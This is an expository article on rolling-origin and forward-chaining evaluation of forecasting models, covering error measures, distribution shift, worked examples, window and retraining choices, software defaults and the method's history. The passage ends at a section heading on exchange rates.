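# Rolling-Origin and Forward-Chaining Evaluation of Predictive Models, and Its Limits for Unseen Conditions

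## What does testing on held-back data measure?

Rolling-origin evaluation tests a predictive model on data that are ordered in time. The analyst picks a moment in the past, fits the model to the data up to that moment, compares its predictions with what came next, and then repeats the process from successively later moments. The method is also called forward chaining, walk-forward validation or time-series cross-validation, and it is used in economics, weather prediction, environmental science and machine learning. It appeals to forecasters because, as in real forecasting, the model is fitted without data from the period it has to predict. It is less clear how much a good score proves, especially if the model will be used after conditions have changed, in places without records, or beyond the range of the data. Judging that requires a few ideas that apply to any test on held-back data, whether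 or not the data are ordered in time.

### Loss, and why the training data give too low a figure

A predictive model takes inputs, $x$, and returns a prediction, $\hat y$, of an outcome, $y$. For a forecast of this month's retail sales, the inputs might be last month's sales and the name of the month. Fitting (or training) the model means adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions are as close as possible to the known outcomes in a set of data, called the training data.

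"Close" needs a definition, and a loss supplies it: a rule that turns a prediction and an outcome into a penalty. Two common choices are the absolute error, $|y-\hat y|$, and the squared error, $(y-\hat y)^2$. Averaging over $n$ cases gives the mean absolute error (MAE) and, after a square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE):

$$\text{MAE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|y_i-\hat y_i| \qquad\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}$$

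MAE and RMSE are both in the units of the outcome. MAE weights all errors equally, while RMSE gives larger errors more weight because it squares them. For example, four errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have an MAE of 2 and an RMSE of about 2.6. According to Hodson (2022) in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, neither measure is inherently better, because RMSE is optimal for normally distributed errors and MAE is optimal for errors that follow a Laplacian distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

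The average loss on the training data is usually a poor guide to the loss on new data, because the model has already been fitted to the training outcomes. MIT's *Lecture Notes 7* (2024) give an extreme example. A polynomial of degree 20 can pass exactly through 21 data points, so its training error is zero, but it will almost certainly do badly on a twenty-second point. An exercise in Boston University's *Generalization* fits polynomials of increasing degree to points from a sine wave plus random noise. The training error falls to zero as the degree rises, but the error on fresh points is lowest for a cubic. The extra flexibility of the higher-degree polynomials goes into matching the noise, which statisticians call overfitting.

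Analysts hold some data back from fitting and measure the model's loss on these test data. To compare several models, or several settings of one model, they need another held-back portion, the validation data. If they chose using the test data, they would pick whichever model or setting happened to suit those cases, and its score would overstate how well it predicts other cases. They therefore fit on the training data, choose on the validation data, and measure the chosen model's loss on the test data at the end.

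### K-fold cross-validation and its assumption

Splitting the data three ways leaves less for fitting, and with a small data set the score can depend heavily on which cases happened to land where. K-fold cross-validation eases both problems. The analyst divides the data at random into $k$ parts of roughly equal size, often five or ten, fits the model on all parts but one, and measures the loss on the part left out. After $k$ rounds every case has served once as a test case, and the estimate is the average of all $n$ losses:

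$$\text{CV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(y_i,\ \hat f^{(-i)}(x_i)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss and $\hat f^{(-i)}$ is the model fitted without the part that contains case $i$.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) showed in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of a fitting procedure over many training sets from the same population better than it estimates the error of the particular model one is about to use. In the standard linear model with normal errors and fixed inputs, the estimate does not indicate whether that particular fit is better or worse than average.

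The main assumption of k-fold cross-validation is that the cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). *Cross-validation*, the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, explains this to mean that all cases come from one generating process and that the process has no memory of the cases it has already produced. Repeated throws of one die meet this assumption, but real data rarely do, as the guide notes.

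In a simple example from MIT's notes, someone wants to predict people's salaries from their emails and has 1,000 emails from each of 100 volunteers. The 100,000 emails are not independent cases, because every email from the same sender is paired with the same salary. After a random split, nearly every email in the validation set has others from its sender in the training set. A model that had only learned to recognise 100 writing styles would therefore score very well, but it would be useless for predicting a stranger's salary.

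### One time series, two violations

Monthly retail sales in the United States violate both parts of the i.i.d. assumption. The series in *Validation beyond the random split*, a chapter of Stanford course notes, covers 412 months from January 1992 to April 2026. Each month's figure tends to be close to the previous month's, so the cases are not independent. Sales also rise over the decades, and they are typically about 15% above the trend in December and about 11% below it in February, so the cases are not identically distributed.

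When sales in neighbouring months are dependent, a random split can overstate how well a model forecasts. If the split puts March 2010 in the test data and leaves February and April 2010 in the training data, the model can come close to the March figure by interpolating between them. Someone forecasting March from February would not have had the April figure. Change over time causes a separate problem. A random split spreads the low sales of the 1990s and the high sales of the 2010s evenly over training and test data, so the test months resemble the training months, but next year's sales may be higher than any in the record.

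A process is stationary if its statistical properties do not change over time. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) uses a strong version of this definition, in which any run of consecutive values has the same joint distribution wherever the run begins. Trends and seasonal patterns make a series non-stationary, but dependence between values does not by itself. For example, the number of lynx furs that trappers in Canada sold to the Hudson's Bay Company each year rises and falls in long waves, so each year's number depends on earlier ones. *ARIMA models*, a chapter of the OTexts online forecasting textbook, still classes the series as stationary because the waves have no fixed length or timing. Conversely, a series can be non-stationary without such dependence, as when it consists of a steady upward trend with independent noise around it.

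Stanford's instructors tested how the choice of split affects scores by fitting three linear regressions to the retail data from before 2020. They scored each one on a random fifth of the months, and again on 2013–2019 after fitting it only to the earlier years. For comparison, they included a forecast that involves no fitting and repeats the figure from the same month a year earlier. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for, and it equals 1 when they are perfect.

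| Forecast | $R^2$, random months | $R^2$, 2013–2019 | MAE, 2013–2019 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent months' sales | 0.907 | 0.378 | 27.2 |
| Straight-line trend | 0.933 | 0.446 | 26.1 |
| Annual cycle and same month last year | 0.975 | 0.936 | 9.3 |
| Same month last year, no fitting | – | 0.847 | 15.9 |

All three regressions look excellent on random months, but on later years two of them are less accurate than a forecast based on the calendar alone. The fall in $R^2$ somewhat overstates the drop in accuracy. $R^2$ compares the squared errors with the spread of outcomes in the test data, and outcomes vary much more across the whole period since 1993 than across seven late years, so errors of the same size produce a higher $R^2$ on the random months. The last column is safer evidence because it compares all four forecasts on the same months.

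### Test conditions and conditions of use

Armstrong argues in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2001) that a method should ideally be evaluated in the situations where it will be used. This matters because every test estimates the average loss over a particular set of conditions, such as times, places and inputs. The result applies to the conditions of use only if they resemble the test conditions in the respects that affect the loss.

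In symbols, let $P_{\text{test}}$ be the distribution that the test cases come from and $P_{\text{use}}$ the distribution of the cases for which someone wants predictions. A model $f$ then has two expected losses, where $\mathbb E$ stands for an average over the distribution in question:

$$R_{\text{test}}(f)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{test}}}\big[\ell(y,f(x))\big] \qquad R_{\text{use}}(f)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{use}}}\big[\ell(y,f(x))\big]$$

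Held-back data estimate $R_{\text{test}}$, but the user cares about $R_{\text{use}}$. More test data of the same kind will make the estimate of $R_{\text{test}}$ more precise but will not reduce the difference between $R_{\text{test}}$ and $R_{\text{use}}$.

That distance has two parts. Write $L_{\text{test}}(x)$ for the average loss at inputs $x$ when outcomes follow from inputs as they did in the test, and $L_{\text{use}}(x)$ for the average loss at the same inputs under the conditions of use. A decomposition in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) then amounts to:

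$$R_{\text{use}}-R_{\text{test}}=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\text{use}}[L_{\text{test}}(x)]-\mathbb E_{\text{test}}[L_{\text{test}}(x)]}_{\text{different inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\text{use}}[L_{\text{use}}(x)-L_{\text{test}}(x)]}_{\text{different relation}}$$

Suppose a model of electricity demand has an average error of 2 units on mild days and 6 on hot days. If a fifth of the test days are hot, its test error is 2.8. If half the days are hot when the model is later used, its error rises to 4.0, although it is as accurate as before on each kind of day. This is covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the inputs. Suppose also that many households have bought air conditioners, so the same temperature now leads to more demand, and the error on hot days rises to 9. This is conditional shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. The overall error is now 5.5, which is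 2.7 above the test error. Covariate shift accounts for 1.2 of that increase and conditional shift for 1.5.

Many statisticians use "covariate shift" only when the relation between inputs and outcome stays fixed, and *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) takes this as its standard assumption. *FLUXtrapolation* (Fries, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any change in the inputs, whether or not the relation also changes. The broader sense is more convenient for forecasting, where both often change together.

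The decomposition also requires $L_{\text{test}}(x)$ to exist for every input that will occur in use. Often it does not, so the difference between interpolation and extrapolation matters. Interpolation is prediction within the range of times, places or input values that the training data cover, and extrapolation is prediction outside that range. Predicting March 2010 from February and April is interpolation. In an example from MIT, the data on television advertising stop at budgets of $300,000, so a prediction for budgets of $300,000 to $400,000 is extrapolation. A forecast always extrapolates in time, and it may also extrapolate in its inputs, because tomorrow could be an ordinary day or the hottest on record.

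Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the training distribution does not determine how outcomes relate to inputs outside the data, so the usual measures of conditional shift can take any value there. Their own measure avoids this by pairing inputs from the new distribution with nearby inputs from the old one and comparing the outcomes. It gives a bound on the error, provided that neither the model's predictions nor the loss change too abruptly. But estimating the measure requires outcomes from the new conditions, which a forecaster does not have yet.

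### Three aims

People who test a model on past data may want to know how accurate it will be under various conditions. The most modest aim is to estimate its accuracy in later periods of the same process, such as retail sales in an ordinary year. The process need not be stationary. Sales can keep growing and peaking in December, as long as the growth and seasonal pattern continue much as before. The regression with the annual cycle did well on 2013–2019 because both continued. Tests from successive past origins closely resemble forecasting under these conditions.

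It is harder to estimate how accurate a model will be after the process that generates the data changes. Retail sales in the spring of 2020 no longer followed the pattern of previous decades, and no split of the data through the end of 2019 could have included a pandemic month in the test set.

The remaining aim is to predict accurately in new places or input ranges, whether or not the predictions also extend forward in time. For example, Fries and colleagues work on predicting how much carbon dioxide and water vapour ecosystems exchange with the atmosphere. Only measurement towers record these flows directly. The 207 tower sites in their data cluster in North America and Europe, but users of such models want estimates for the whole globe.

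The benchmark by Fries and colleagues tests models on later years at known sites, on 40 new sites chosen at random, and on the 40 warmest sites after training only on cooler ones. The inputs differed least from the training data in the later years and most at the warmest sites. Conditional shift did not follow that order. Fries and colleagues estimated it for evapotranspiration, the water that plants and soil give off, by adjusting for the change in inputs and measuring how much the error still rose. The rise was pronounced in later years at known sites and at the warmest sites, and smaller at the randomly chosen new sites. Some of it may be due to dependence between neighbouring hours, if these fell on both sides of the random splits used for the baseline error. Still, knowing a site is not enough reason to assume that a later period there comes from the same process.

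## How is a rolling-origin evaluation carried out?

A forecast's origin is the last moment whose data the model may use, and its horizon, written $h$, is how far beyond the origin the forecast reaches. A forecast of March sales that uses data through January has a horizon of two months. In fixed-origin evaluation, the analyst tests from only one origin and uses the last part of the data as the test set. Svetunkov (2025) explains in *Rolling Origin* that analysts roll the origin forward instead because an outlier or a sudden shift in level can make a poor model beat a more suitable one in a single test.

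### The procedure and the formula

For a series of $T$ observations, $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the steps are these.

1. Choose the methods to compare, the horizons and a loss $L$. Include a very simple method, such as repeating the last value, as a benchmark.
2. Choose the length of the first training set, $n_0$, and place the first origin at its end, so that $t=n_0$.
3. Fit each method using only the data up to $t$. If it has settings to tune, tune them on those data too.
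4. Forecast $y_{t+h}$ for each horizon $h$.
5. Compare the forecasts with the outcomes, and record each loss with its origin and horizon.
6. Move the origin forward by $s$ periods and repeat steps 3 to 5 until no outcomes remain.
7. Average the losses over the origins, separately for each horizon.

Write $\hat y_{t+h|t}$ for the forecast of $y_{t+h}$ made at origin $t$, and $O_h$ for the set of origins $n_0,\ n_0+s,\ n_0+2s,\dots$ that are no later than $T-h$. The estimated error at horizon $h$ is

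$$E(h)=\frac{1}{|O_h|}\sum_{t\in O_h}L\big(y_{t+h},\ \hat y_{t+h|t}\big)$$

where $|O_h|$ is the number of origins in the set. With the absolute error as the loss, $E(h)$ is the MAE at that horizon. With the squared error, its square root is the RMSE.

Each time the origin moves, outcomes just used as test data join the training data. This is legitimate because a real forecaster would have seen them by then. After the evaluation, the analyst usually refits the chosen method to the whole record and uses that model for real forecasts. This final model has not been tested, and $E(h)$ describes how the same method performed when fitted at earlier origins.

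### A worked example

This example uses the series 10, 12, 11, 13, 14, 13, 15, 16, with four initial observations, a horizon of 1 and a step of 1. The origins are the fourth to the seventh observations, and the values to forecast are the fifth to the eighth. The first of the three methods compared repeats the last value, the second takes the mean of all values so far (the expanding mean), and the third takes the mean of the last four values. The table gives each forecast, with its absolute error in brackets.

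| Origin | Next value | Last value | Expanding mean | Mean of last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 13 (1) | 11.5 (2.5) | 11.5 (2.5) |
| 5 | 13 | 14 (1) | 12 (1) | 12.5 (0.5) |
| 6 | 15 | 13 (2) | 12.17 (2.83) | 12.75 (2.25) |
| 7 | 16 | 15 (1) | 12.57 (3.43) | 13.75 (2.25) |
| MAE | | 1.25 | 2.44 | 1.875 |

Repeating the last value does best because the series is rising and both means lag behind it. A single test with its origin at the fifth observation would have favoured the four-value mean, with an error of 0.5 against 1 for each of the other methods. The four-value mean was forecasting too low, but the series happened to dip at the sixth observation, which brought it closer to the forecast. With the origin one observation earlier, the same method had an error of 2.5.

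### Choosing origins and horizons

The first training set has to be long enough for the method to work. A model of an annual cycle needs at least a year of data and preferably several. Starting early gives more origins, but the first models are then fitted to little data, and their errors may overstate the error of a model fitted to the full record. Starting late leaves few errors to average.

In R-bloggers' *Time series cross-validation using fable* (2021), the statistician Rob Hyndman starts with a training set of the first 12 quarters of Australian beer production and adds one quarter at a time until he has 207 training sets. The last set contains the entire series, so it leaves no outcome to predict. This means 206 forecasts can be scored at a horizon of one quarter and 203 at a horizon of four.

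A step of 1 uses every available origin but requires the most computation. Neighbouring origins share most of their training data, and at longer horizons their forecasts cover overlapping periods, so doubling the number of origins does not double the information. Larger steps require less computation but can cover the seasons unevenly. For example, with monthly data, a horizon of 1 and a step of 12, every forecast would be for the same calendar month. The test period should also cover the seasons evenly, which is why Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, used a full year of test data.

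SAS's *Rob Hyndman on time series cross validation* (2016) recommends that a single held-back test set cover about the most recent 20% of the history, and at least the forecast horizon. The post presents rolling origins as the remedy when a record is too short for that. This role is too narrow, because an unusual test period can also be misleading when the record is long.

The forecast horizon should be chosen to suit the decision that the forecast supports. In an example from SAS, a company can do nothing about supply or demand over the next two weeks, so it needs the forecast for three weeks ahead, and accuracy one week ahead would be a poor substitute. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that forecasting at very different horizons can involve very different tasks. The dependence between neighbouring values may matter most one step ahead, but 400 steps ahead it may be irrelevant, and the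 trend and seasonal pattern may matter more. The best method at one horizon therefore may not be the best at another.

### Averaging over origins, horizons and series

Near the end of the record, there are too few remaining observations to score forecasts at the longer horizons. The analyst can either stop the origins early enough to score every horizon or accept fewer errors at the longer ones. The guide to Svetunkov's software, hosted by the R Project, illustrates both designs with 25 observations, eight origins and horizons of one to three steps. If the origins run from 15 to 22, each horizon has eight errors. If they run from 17 to 24, there are eight errors at one step, seven at two and six at three. The second design leaves two more observations for the first training set, which helps when data are scarce, but the average errors for different horizons come from different sets of origins.

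In the worked series, only origins 4, 5 and 6 have outcomes at a horizon of 2, and repeating the last value gives absolute errors of 0, 1 and 3. The MAE is 1.33, compared with 1.25 at a horizon of 1. This apparent loss of accuracy comes entirely from leaving out origin 7, because the MAE at a horizon of 1 is also 1.33 over the same three origins.

An analyst who needs one number can average over horizons, giving more weight to those that matter most to the decision. The RMSE also depends on whether the analyst averages before or after taking the square root. In the worked example, the absolute errors of the last-value method are 1, 1, 2 and 1, so the root of the mean squared error is 1.32. Computing an RMSE at each origin and averaging the four results gives 1.25. This equals the MAE, because with one forecast per origin, the RMSE at each origin is the absolute error.

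Many companies forecast thousands of series at once, and a plain average of errors would then mostly reflect the products that sell in the largest quantities. Analysts therefore often scale the errors of each series before averaging. The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) divides the mean squared forecast error by the mean squared change in the training data:

$$\text{RMSSE}=\sqrt{\frac{\frac1h\sum_{i=1}^{h}\big(y_{t+i}-\hat y_{t+i|t}\big)^2}{\frac1{t-m}\sum_{j=m+1}^{t}\big(y_j-y_{j-m}\big)^2}}$$

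Here $m$ is the lag of the comparison, which is 1 for the change since the previous period or 7 for the change since the same day last week. This version pools all horizons up to $h$.

Scaled errors still need to be summarized across series. The arithmetic mean reflects very large errors on a few series, which the median hides. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, a model that is perfect on one series and bad on all the others can come out best under the geometric mean, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. Storing every forecast with its origin, as in the output of Nixtla's *Cross-validation Tutorial*, is safest because any of these summaries can be computed later.

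### Expanding and sliding windows

An expanding window of training data runs from the start of the record to the origin, so it grows at each step. A sliding window also ends at the origin but has a constant length, so the oldest observations drop out as new ones arrive. In the worked example, the expanding mean and the mean of the last four values both average the training data, the first with an expanding window and the second with a sliding one.

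A simple case shows what the choice involves. Suppose a series rises by $b$ per period, with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ around the rising line, and the forecast for the next period is the mean of the last $n$ values. The mean lies $b(n+1)/2$ below the next point on the line, so the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)+\frac{b^2(n+1)^2}{4}$$

A longer window averages out more noise, which shrinks the first term, but it also includes older observations, which increases the second. If $\sigma=1$ and $b=0.1$, the best window has six observations and an expected squared error of 1.29, compared with 2.01 for one observation and 2.15 for twenty. If $b=0$, more data always help, so the expanding window is better.

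The effect of choosing an expanding or sliding window also depends on how the method treats old data. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, the choice makes little difference to exponential smoothing, a family of methods that already give recent values the most weight. It can matter for machine-learning models that predict from a few recent values and treat all training examples alike, regardless of date. They recommend an expanding window for short series, and also mention a hybrid that expands at first and slides once enough data have accumulated. The choice is harder after an abrupt break, because at first almost all the data predate the break.

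The test should match how people will use the model. *Model validation*, a set of online course notes, gives the example of analysts of daily securities prices, who commonly fit their models to six months, one year or two years of returns. A standard expanding-window test might fit those models to more than ten years of data, so its score would not measure how well they perform when fitted to the shorter periods analysts use.

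### Refitting and updating

When new data arrive, an analyst can update a model without refitting it. Suppose a regression predicts next month's sales from the latest month's sales. Updating means entering the new month's sales as the input and keeping the old coefficients, while refitting means estimating the coefficients again. R-bloggers' *Variations on rolling forecasts* has code for both, applied to monthly house sales. In the worked example, using the mean of the first four values without ever refitting it would give a forecast of 11.5 every time and raise the MAE from 2.44 to 3.0.

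Hewamalage and colleagues report that forecasters usually refit traditional statistical models at every origin, whereas users of machine learning mostly update and retrain their models only occasionally. Machine-learning models often run on high-frequency data, such as readings taken every five minutes, which makes refitting at every origin impractical. If a company will retrain its model once a month, the evaluation should also retrain it monthly, because refitting at every origin would test a more recently trained model than the one in use.

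Zanotti measured how much the schedule matters for global models, which learn one set of parameters from many series at once, whereas local models are fitted to one series each. The study used retail data from two forecasting competitions. The M5 data contain daily sales of Walmart products in ten stores from 2011 to 2016, and Zanotti kept the 28,298 series with at least two years of data. The data from VN1, held in 2024, contain weekly sales of 15,053 products from 46 retailers.

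Zanotti tested ten models, which were linear regression, four methods based on decision trees and five neural networks. Two were too slow for M5, so only eight were tested there. Zanotti used an expanding window and moved the origin one period at a time through a test year, forecasting 28 days ahead over 364 days in M5 and 13 weeks ahead over 52 weeks in VN1. This allows 337 complete forecasts per series in M5 and 40 in VN1. The ten retraining schedules ranged from every week to never. Under "never", the model was fitted once, before the test year, and then only updated.

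Zanotti scored single-valued forecasts with the RMSSE. The models also forecast quantiles, such as the level that sales should stay below 95% of the time. For a quantile of level $q$, the loss is $q$ times the shortfall if the forecast is too low and $1-q$ times the excess if it is too high, scaled and averaged over 14 levels. These are the results for five of the eight models on M5, with lower values better in every column:

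| Model | RMSSE, weekly | RMSSE, never | Quantile loss, weekly | Quantile loss, never | Hours, weekly | Hours, never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (trees) | 0.738 | 0.736 | 0.245 | 0.254 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| LightGBM (trees) | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.247 | 0.252 | 12.3 | 1.2 |
| CatBoost (trees) | 0.931 | 0.941 | 0.282 | 0.272 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Multilayer perceptron (network) | 0.804 | 0.802 | 0.263 | 0.277 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
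| Temporal convolutional (network) | 0.849 | 0.845 | 0.272 | 0.284 | 9.3 | 6.3 |

A year without retraining barely changed the RMSSE, and Zanotti found no statistically significant difference in it between the retraining schedules. The quantile forecasts got slightly worse in most models, by about 5% for the multilayer perceptron. Computing time fell steeply for the tree-based models and much less for the neural networks. For a retailer with 200,000 products and 5,000 stores, Zanotti estimates an average computing cost of about $755,000 with weekly retraining, $380,000 with retraining every 30 days and $270,000 with none.

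On VN1, some models became more accurate with less retraining. The RMSSE of NHITS, a neural network for forecasting, fell from 1.705 with weekly retraining to 1.451 with none. But the VN1 results are weaker evidence. Linear regression had an RMSSE of about 7.5 under every schedule, five times that of the best networks, and retraining could hardly make such a poor model accurate. Two other networks scored exactly 1.960 under all ten schedules, which suggests that they had learned very little that retraining could change. Zanotti describes the loss in quantile accuracy as typically within 5–6%, but it was about 12% for those two networks on VN1.

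The main limitation, which Zanotti acknowledges, is that demand patterns in both data sets were fairly stable. Old parameters remain good as long as the process that produced them continues, so the study shows how often to retrain in stable conditions but cannot show how fast an old model fails when conditions change. Zanotti suggests that companies could monitor forecast errors and retrain when these pass a threshold, but did not test this.

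A follow-up study, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025), added 2,557 daily series from M4, a competition with data from many fields. Less frequent retraining again left the accuracy of global models largely intact. It also made the forecast for a given date change less from one origin to the next. Zanotti suggests retraining every 21 to 30 days for daily data and up to every eight weeks for weekly data. This advice does not carry over to local models, which are fitted separately to each series, because exponential smoothing on M5 became steadily less accurate as the interval between refits grew. The advice does seem to extend to averages of several global models. *The cost of ensembling* (Zanotti, 2025) found that retraining them less often cut costs with minimal effect on accuracy.

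### Tuning inside each training window

Most models have settings that fitting does not determine, such as the number of past values a regression uses or the depth of a decision tree. Reporting the lowest $E(h)$ among fifty settings would understate the model's error on new data, because the same test data were used to choose the setting.

One remedy is to set aside the final stretch of the record and then run the rolling-origin evaluation on the rest, as in Packt's *Performing forward-chaining cross-validation*. The analyst uses the evaluation to choose a setting and the reserved stretch to score it. This is simple and takes little computation, but the score comes from a single late period, which is also the weakness of a fixed-origin evaluation.

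Nested evaluation avoids that by repeating the choice at every origin. At each outer origin $t$, the analyst does the following:

1. Take only the data up to $t$ and run a smaller rolling-origin evaluation within them, from inner origins earlier than $t$, scoring only outcomes up to $t$.
2. Pick the setting with the lowest average loss in this inner evaluation.
3. Fit the model with that setting to all the training data up to $t$.
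4. Forecast the outcomes after $t$ and record the loss.

The reported score is the average of the outer losses. The chosen setting may change from one origin to the next, so the score measures the whole procedure of tuning, fitting and forecasting.

The worked series can show this on a small scale, with the choice among the three methods as the setting. At origin 5, each method has one earlier error, from origin 4, and repeating the last value has the smallest. It also has the lowest average earlier error at origins 6 and 7. The nested procedure therefore uses it at all three origins and makes errors of 1, 2 and 1, an average of 1.33. Someone who picked the best method at each origin with hindsight would use the four-value mean at origin 5 instead and report an average of 1.17. That choice requires knowing the sixth value in advance, so no forecaster could have achieved this average.

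Nesting requires a lot of computation. With 24 outer origins, 12 inner origins for each and ten settings, the analyst must fit the model 2,880 times for tuning and 24 more times for the outer forecasts. This is one reason many studies fix the settings beforehand. Zanotti took them from leading competition entries where possible and otherwise used the software's defaults, without retuning at any origin. The results on retraining therefore concern updates to the models' parameters, and frequent retuning might have a different effect.

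### Software defaults and names

Software packages have defaults for many of these choices. By default, scikit-learn's *TimeSeriesSplit* makes five splits with an expanding window and no gap between training and test data. Each test block contains one-sixth of the observations, rounded down. For the 412 months of US retail sales, this gives a first training set of 72 months and five test blocks of 68 months each. The function assumes equally spaced observations.

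These defaults suit few forecasters. If the model receives no new data within a block, it must forecast up to 68 months ahead. If its inputs include the previous month's sales, each forecast is only one month ahead, but by the end of the block the model's coefficients are more than five years old. An analyst who refits every month should set the test size to 1 and use many more splits.

The `tsCV` function in R comes closer to the textbook procedure. According to Hyndman's documentation, it uses a horizon of 1, an expanding window and every possible origin from the first observation onwards, and it leaves an error blank where the series is too short for the method. It returns the individual errors, so the user must choose how to average them. Each error is indexed by its origin, so in the worked example the error of 0.5 would appear at position 5, although the outcome is the sixth value.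 The `ro` function in Svetunkov's package likewise expands the training window by default and keeps the number of errors equal across horizons. Business Science's *TimeSeriesCVSplitter* uses a sliding window by default, so two analysts who accept the defaults can run quite different tests on the same data.

The procedure has several names. Forecasters traditionally use the term "rolling origin". In a 2011 post on R-bloggers, Hyndman prefers "time series cross-validation", because the method resembles leave-one-out cross-validation (k-fold cross-validation with one case in each fold). Hyndman's code for house sales uses that name only for the version that refits the model at each origin. Researchers who work with streaming data call the procedure "prequential" or "interleaved-test-then-train" evaluation, as Hewamalage and colleagues note.

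"Rolling window" is the most confusing of these terms. Nixtla uses it for the whole evaluation, while Business Science and Hewamalage and colleagues use it for a training window of constant length. Readers who see the term in a paper should check whether old data are dropped from the training set, and whether the model was refitted at each origin or only given new data.

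## Where did the method come from?

The method has several names because different groups used it to solve different problems. From the 1970s onwards, forecasters, economists, statisticians and traders began testing predictions made from successive points in the past.

### Error limits from real forecast errors

One problem was estimating how far a forecast might be from the outcome. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability, such as 95%. Forecasters usually compute one by assuming that the fitted model is correct and that its errors are normally distributed. A 95% interval then extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the forecast. If either assumption is wrong, the interval can be wrong too.

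In 1971, Williams and Goodman proposed building prediction intervals from a record of actual forecast errors. *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts* (Gardner, 1988) explains that they collected these errors by moving the origin through a series one observation at a time and refitting the model at each step. Adding the range that holds the middle 95% of the errors at a given horizon to a new forecast gives a 95% interval.

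Williams and Goodman used monthly counts of business telephone lines in service. According to Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, the errors were closer to a gamma distribution, which is lopsided, than to a normal one. Williams and Goodman took their limits directly from the recorded errors, so they did not have to assume a distribution, and the results were promising.

The short series in the worked example shows another advantage. The mean of the last four values was too low at all four origins, by 0.5 to 2.5. Its next forecast would be 14.5. Adding the smallest and largest past errors to that forecast gives a range of 15 to 17, which lies entirely above it. Four errors are far too few for a 95% interval, but adding them corrects for the method's tendency to forecast too low.

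The procedure took a lot of computing for its time. Gardner called it tedious and knew of no applications since 1971. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, cite several, the earliest from 1986, and describe the procedure's use as increasing. They also showed that the intervals have the right coverage in the long run, whatever the forecasting method, if the training window has a constant length and the process is stationary and ergodic (meaning that one long record is enough to reveal its average behaviour). In simulations and a study of exchange rates, they found the intervals fairly reliable up to ten steps ahead when there were more than 120 observations.

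That coverage is only an average over time. The interval's width does not change with current conditions, so it can be too wide in calm periods and too narrow in turbulent ones. The stationarity condition also matters. In the worked example, the correction will be right only as long as the series keeps rising at about the same pace.

### A contest between methods

Armstrong and Grohman (1972), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Long-Range Market Forecasting*, also moved the origin forward, but to find out which kind of method forecasts best. They compared three sets of forecasts of US air travel. The first came from experts at the Federal Aviation Administration. The second assumed that traffic would keep growing at its average rate over the previous ten years. The third came from an econometric model that related travel per person to fares, speed, income and safety.

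Armstrong and Grohman started with 1962 as the origin and forecast each year from 1963 to 1968. They then added the actual figures for 1963 and forecast 1964 to 1968, and continued this way until the last origin, 1967, from which they forecast only 1968. This gave 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 forecasts per method. They calculated the growth rate from a sliding ten-year window, but kept the econometric model's coefficients as estimated from data up to 1962. They expected that re-estimating the coefficients would have improved accuracy slightly.

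The average error was 5.8% for the econometric model, 19.3% for the constant growth rate and 28.1% for the experts. For the econometric model, Armstrong and Grohman forecast fares and incomes by extending each one's ten-year growth rate, as someone in 1962 could have done, instead of using the actual future values.

However, they built the model after the events and knew roughly how air travel had developed. They acknowledged this but thought it unlikely to matter much, since they were not experts on the market and the Civil Aeronautics Board had independently developed a very similar model. The 21 forecasts are also not independent. They all concern the same six years, and six of them are for 1968, so a surprise in that year would affect six errors at once. The significance test nevertheless treated the results as 21 separate pairs.

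### Why a good fit was not enough

In the 1980s, forecasting competitions provided much broader evidence that a close fit to past data is a poor guide to future accuracy. The first Makridakis competition, published in 1982, compared methods on 1,001 series from many fields. It used one origin per series and held back the last 6 observations of annual series, 8 of quarterly series and 18 of monthly series.

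Lusk and Belhadjali later computed 95% prediction intervals for a subset of 111 series, using autoregressive moving-average models, which predict from past values and past errors. Gardner reports that only about 80% of the later observations fell inside these intervals, and found 79.1% for the same series using exponential smoothing and assuming normal errors. Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues (1987), in *Confidence intervals*, studied all 1,001 series. The share of observations outside the intervals was close to the theoretical share during fitting but much higher afterwards for most series, horizons and methods, so checking the intervals only against the training data would not have revealed the problem.

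Chatfield gives several reasons why such intervals are too narrow. The errors may not be normal, the analyst may have chosen the wrong model, and the model's coefficients are only estimates. The process itself may also change, as many economic series did after the oil crisis of 1973. Gardner gives an example in which the trend of a quarterly series changed sharply after the origin, and five of the eight later observations fell outside the normal interval.

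Gardner widened the intervals using Chebyshev's inequality. For any distribution with a finite variance, the probability of a value more than $k$ standard deviations from the mean is at most $1/k^2$. Setting this bound to 5% gives $k=4.47$, which makes the intervals about 2.3 times as wide as those based on a normal distribution. They contained 95.8% of later observations in the 111 series, but only 82.7% where the model was fitted to fewer than 20 observations. The extra width is a safety margin and does not measure the actual size of forecast errors. Chatfield objects that such intervals can be too wide to be useful.

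Choosing a model by its fit can also mislead. Chatfield describes neural networks fitted to a well-known airline data series. The standard deviation of their one-step errors was typically about twice as large on the test data as on the training data. The ratio was even larger for the more complicated networks, which forecast worse despite fitting the training data better.

### Exchange rates

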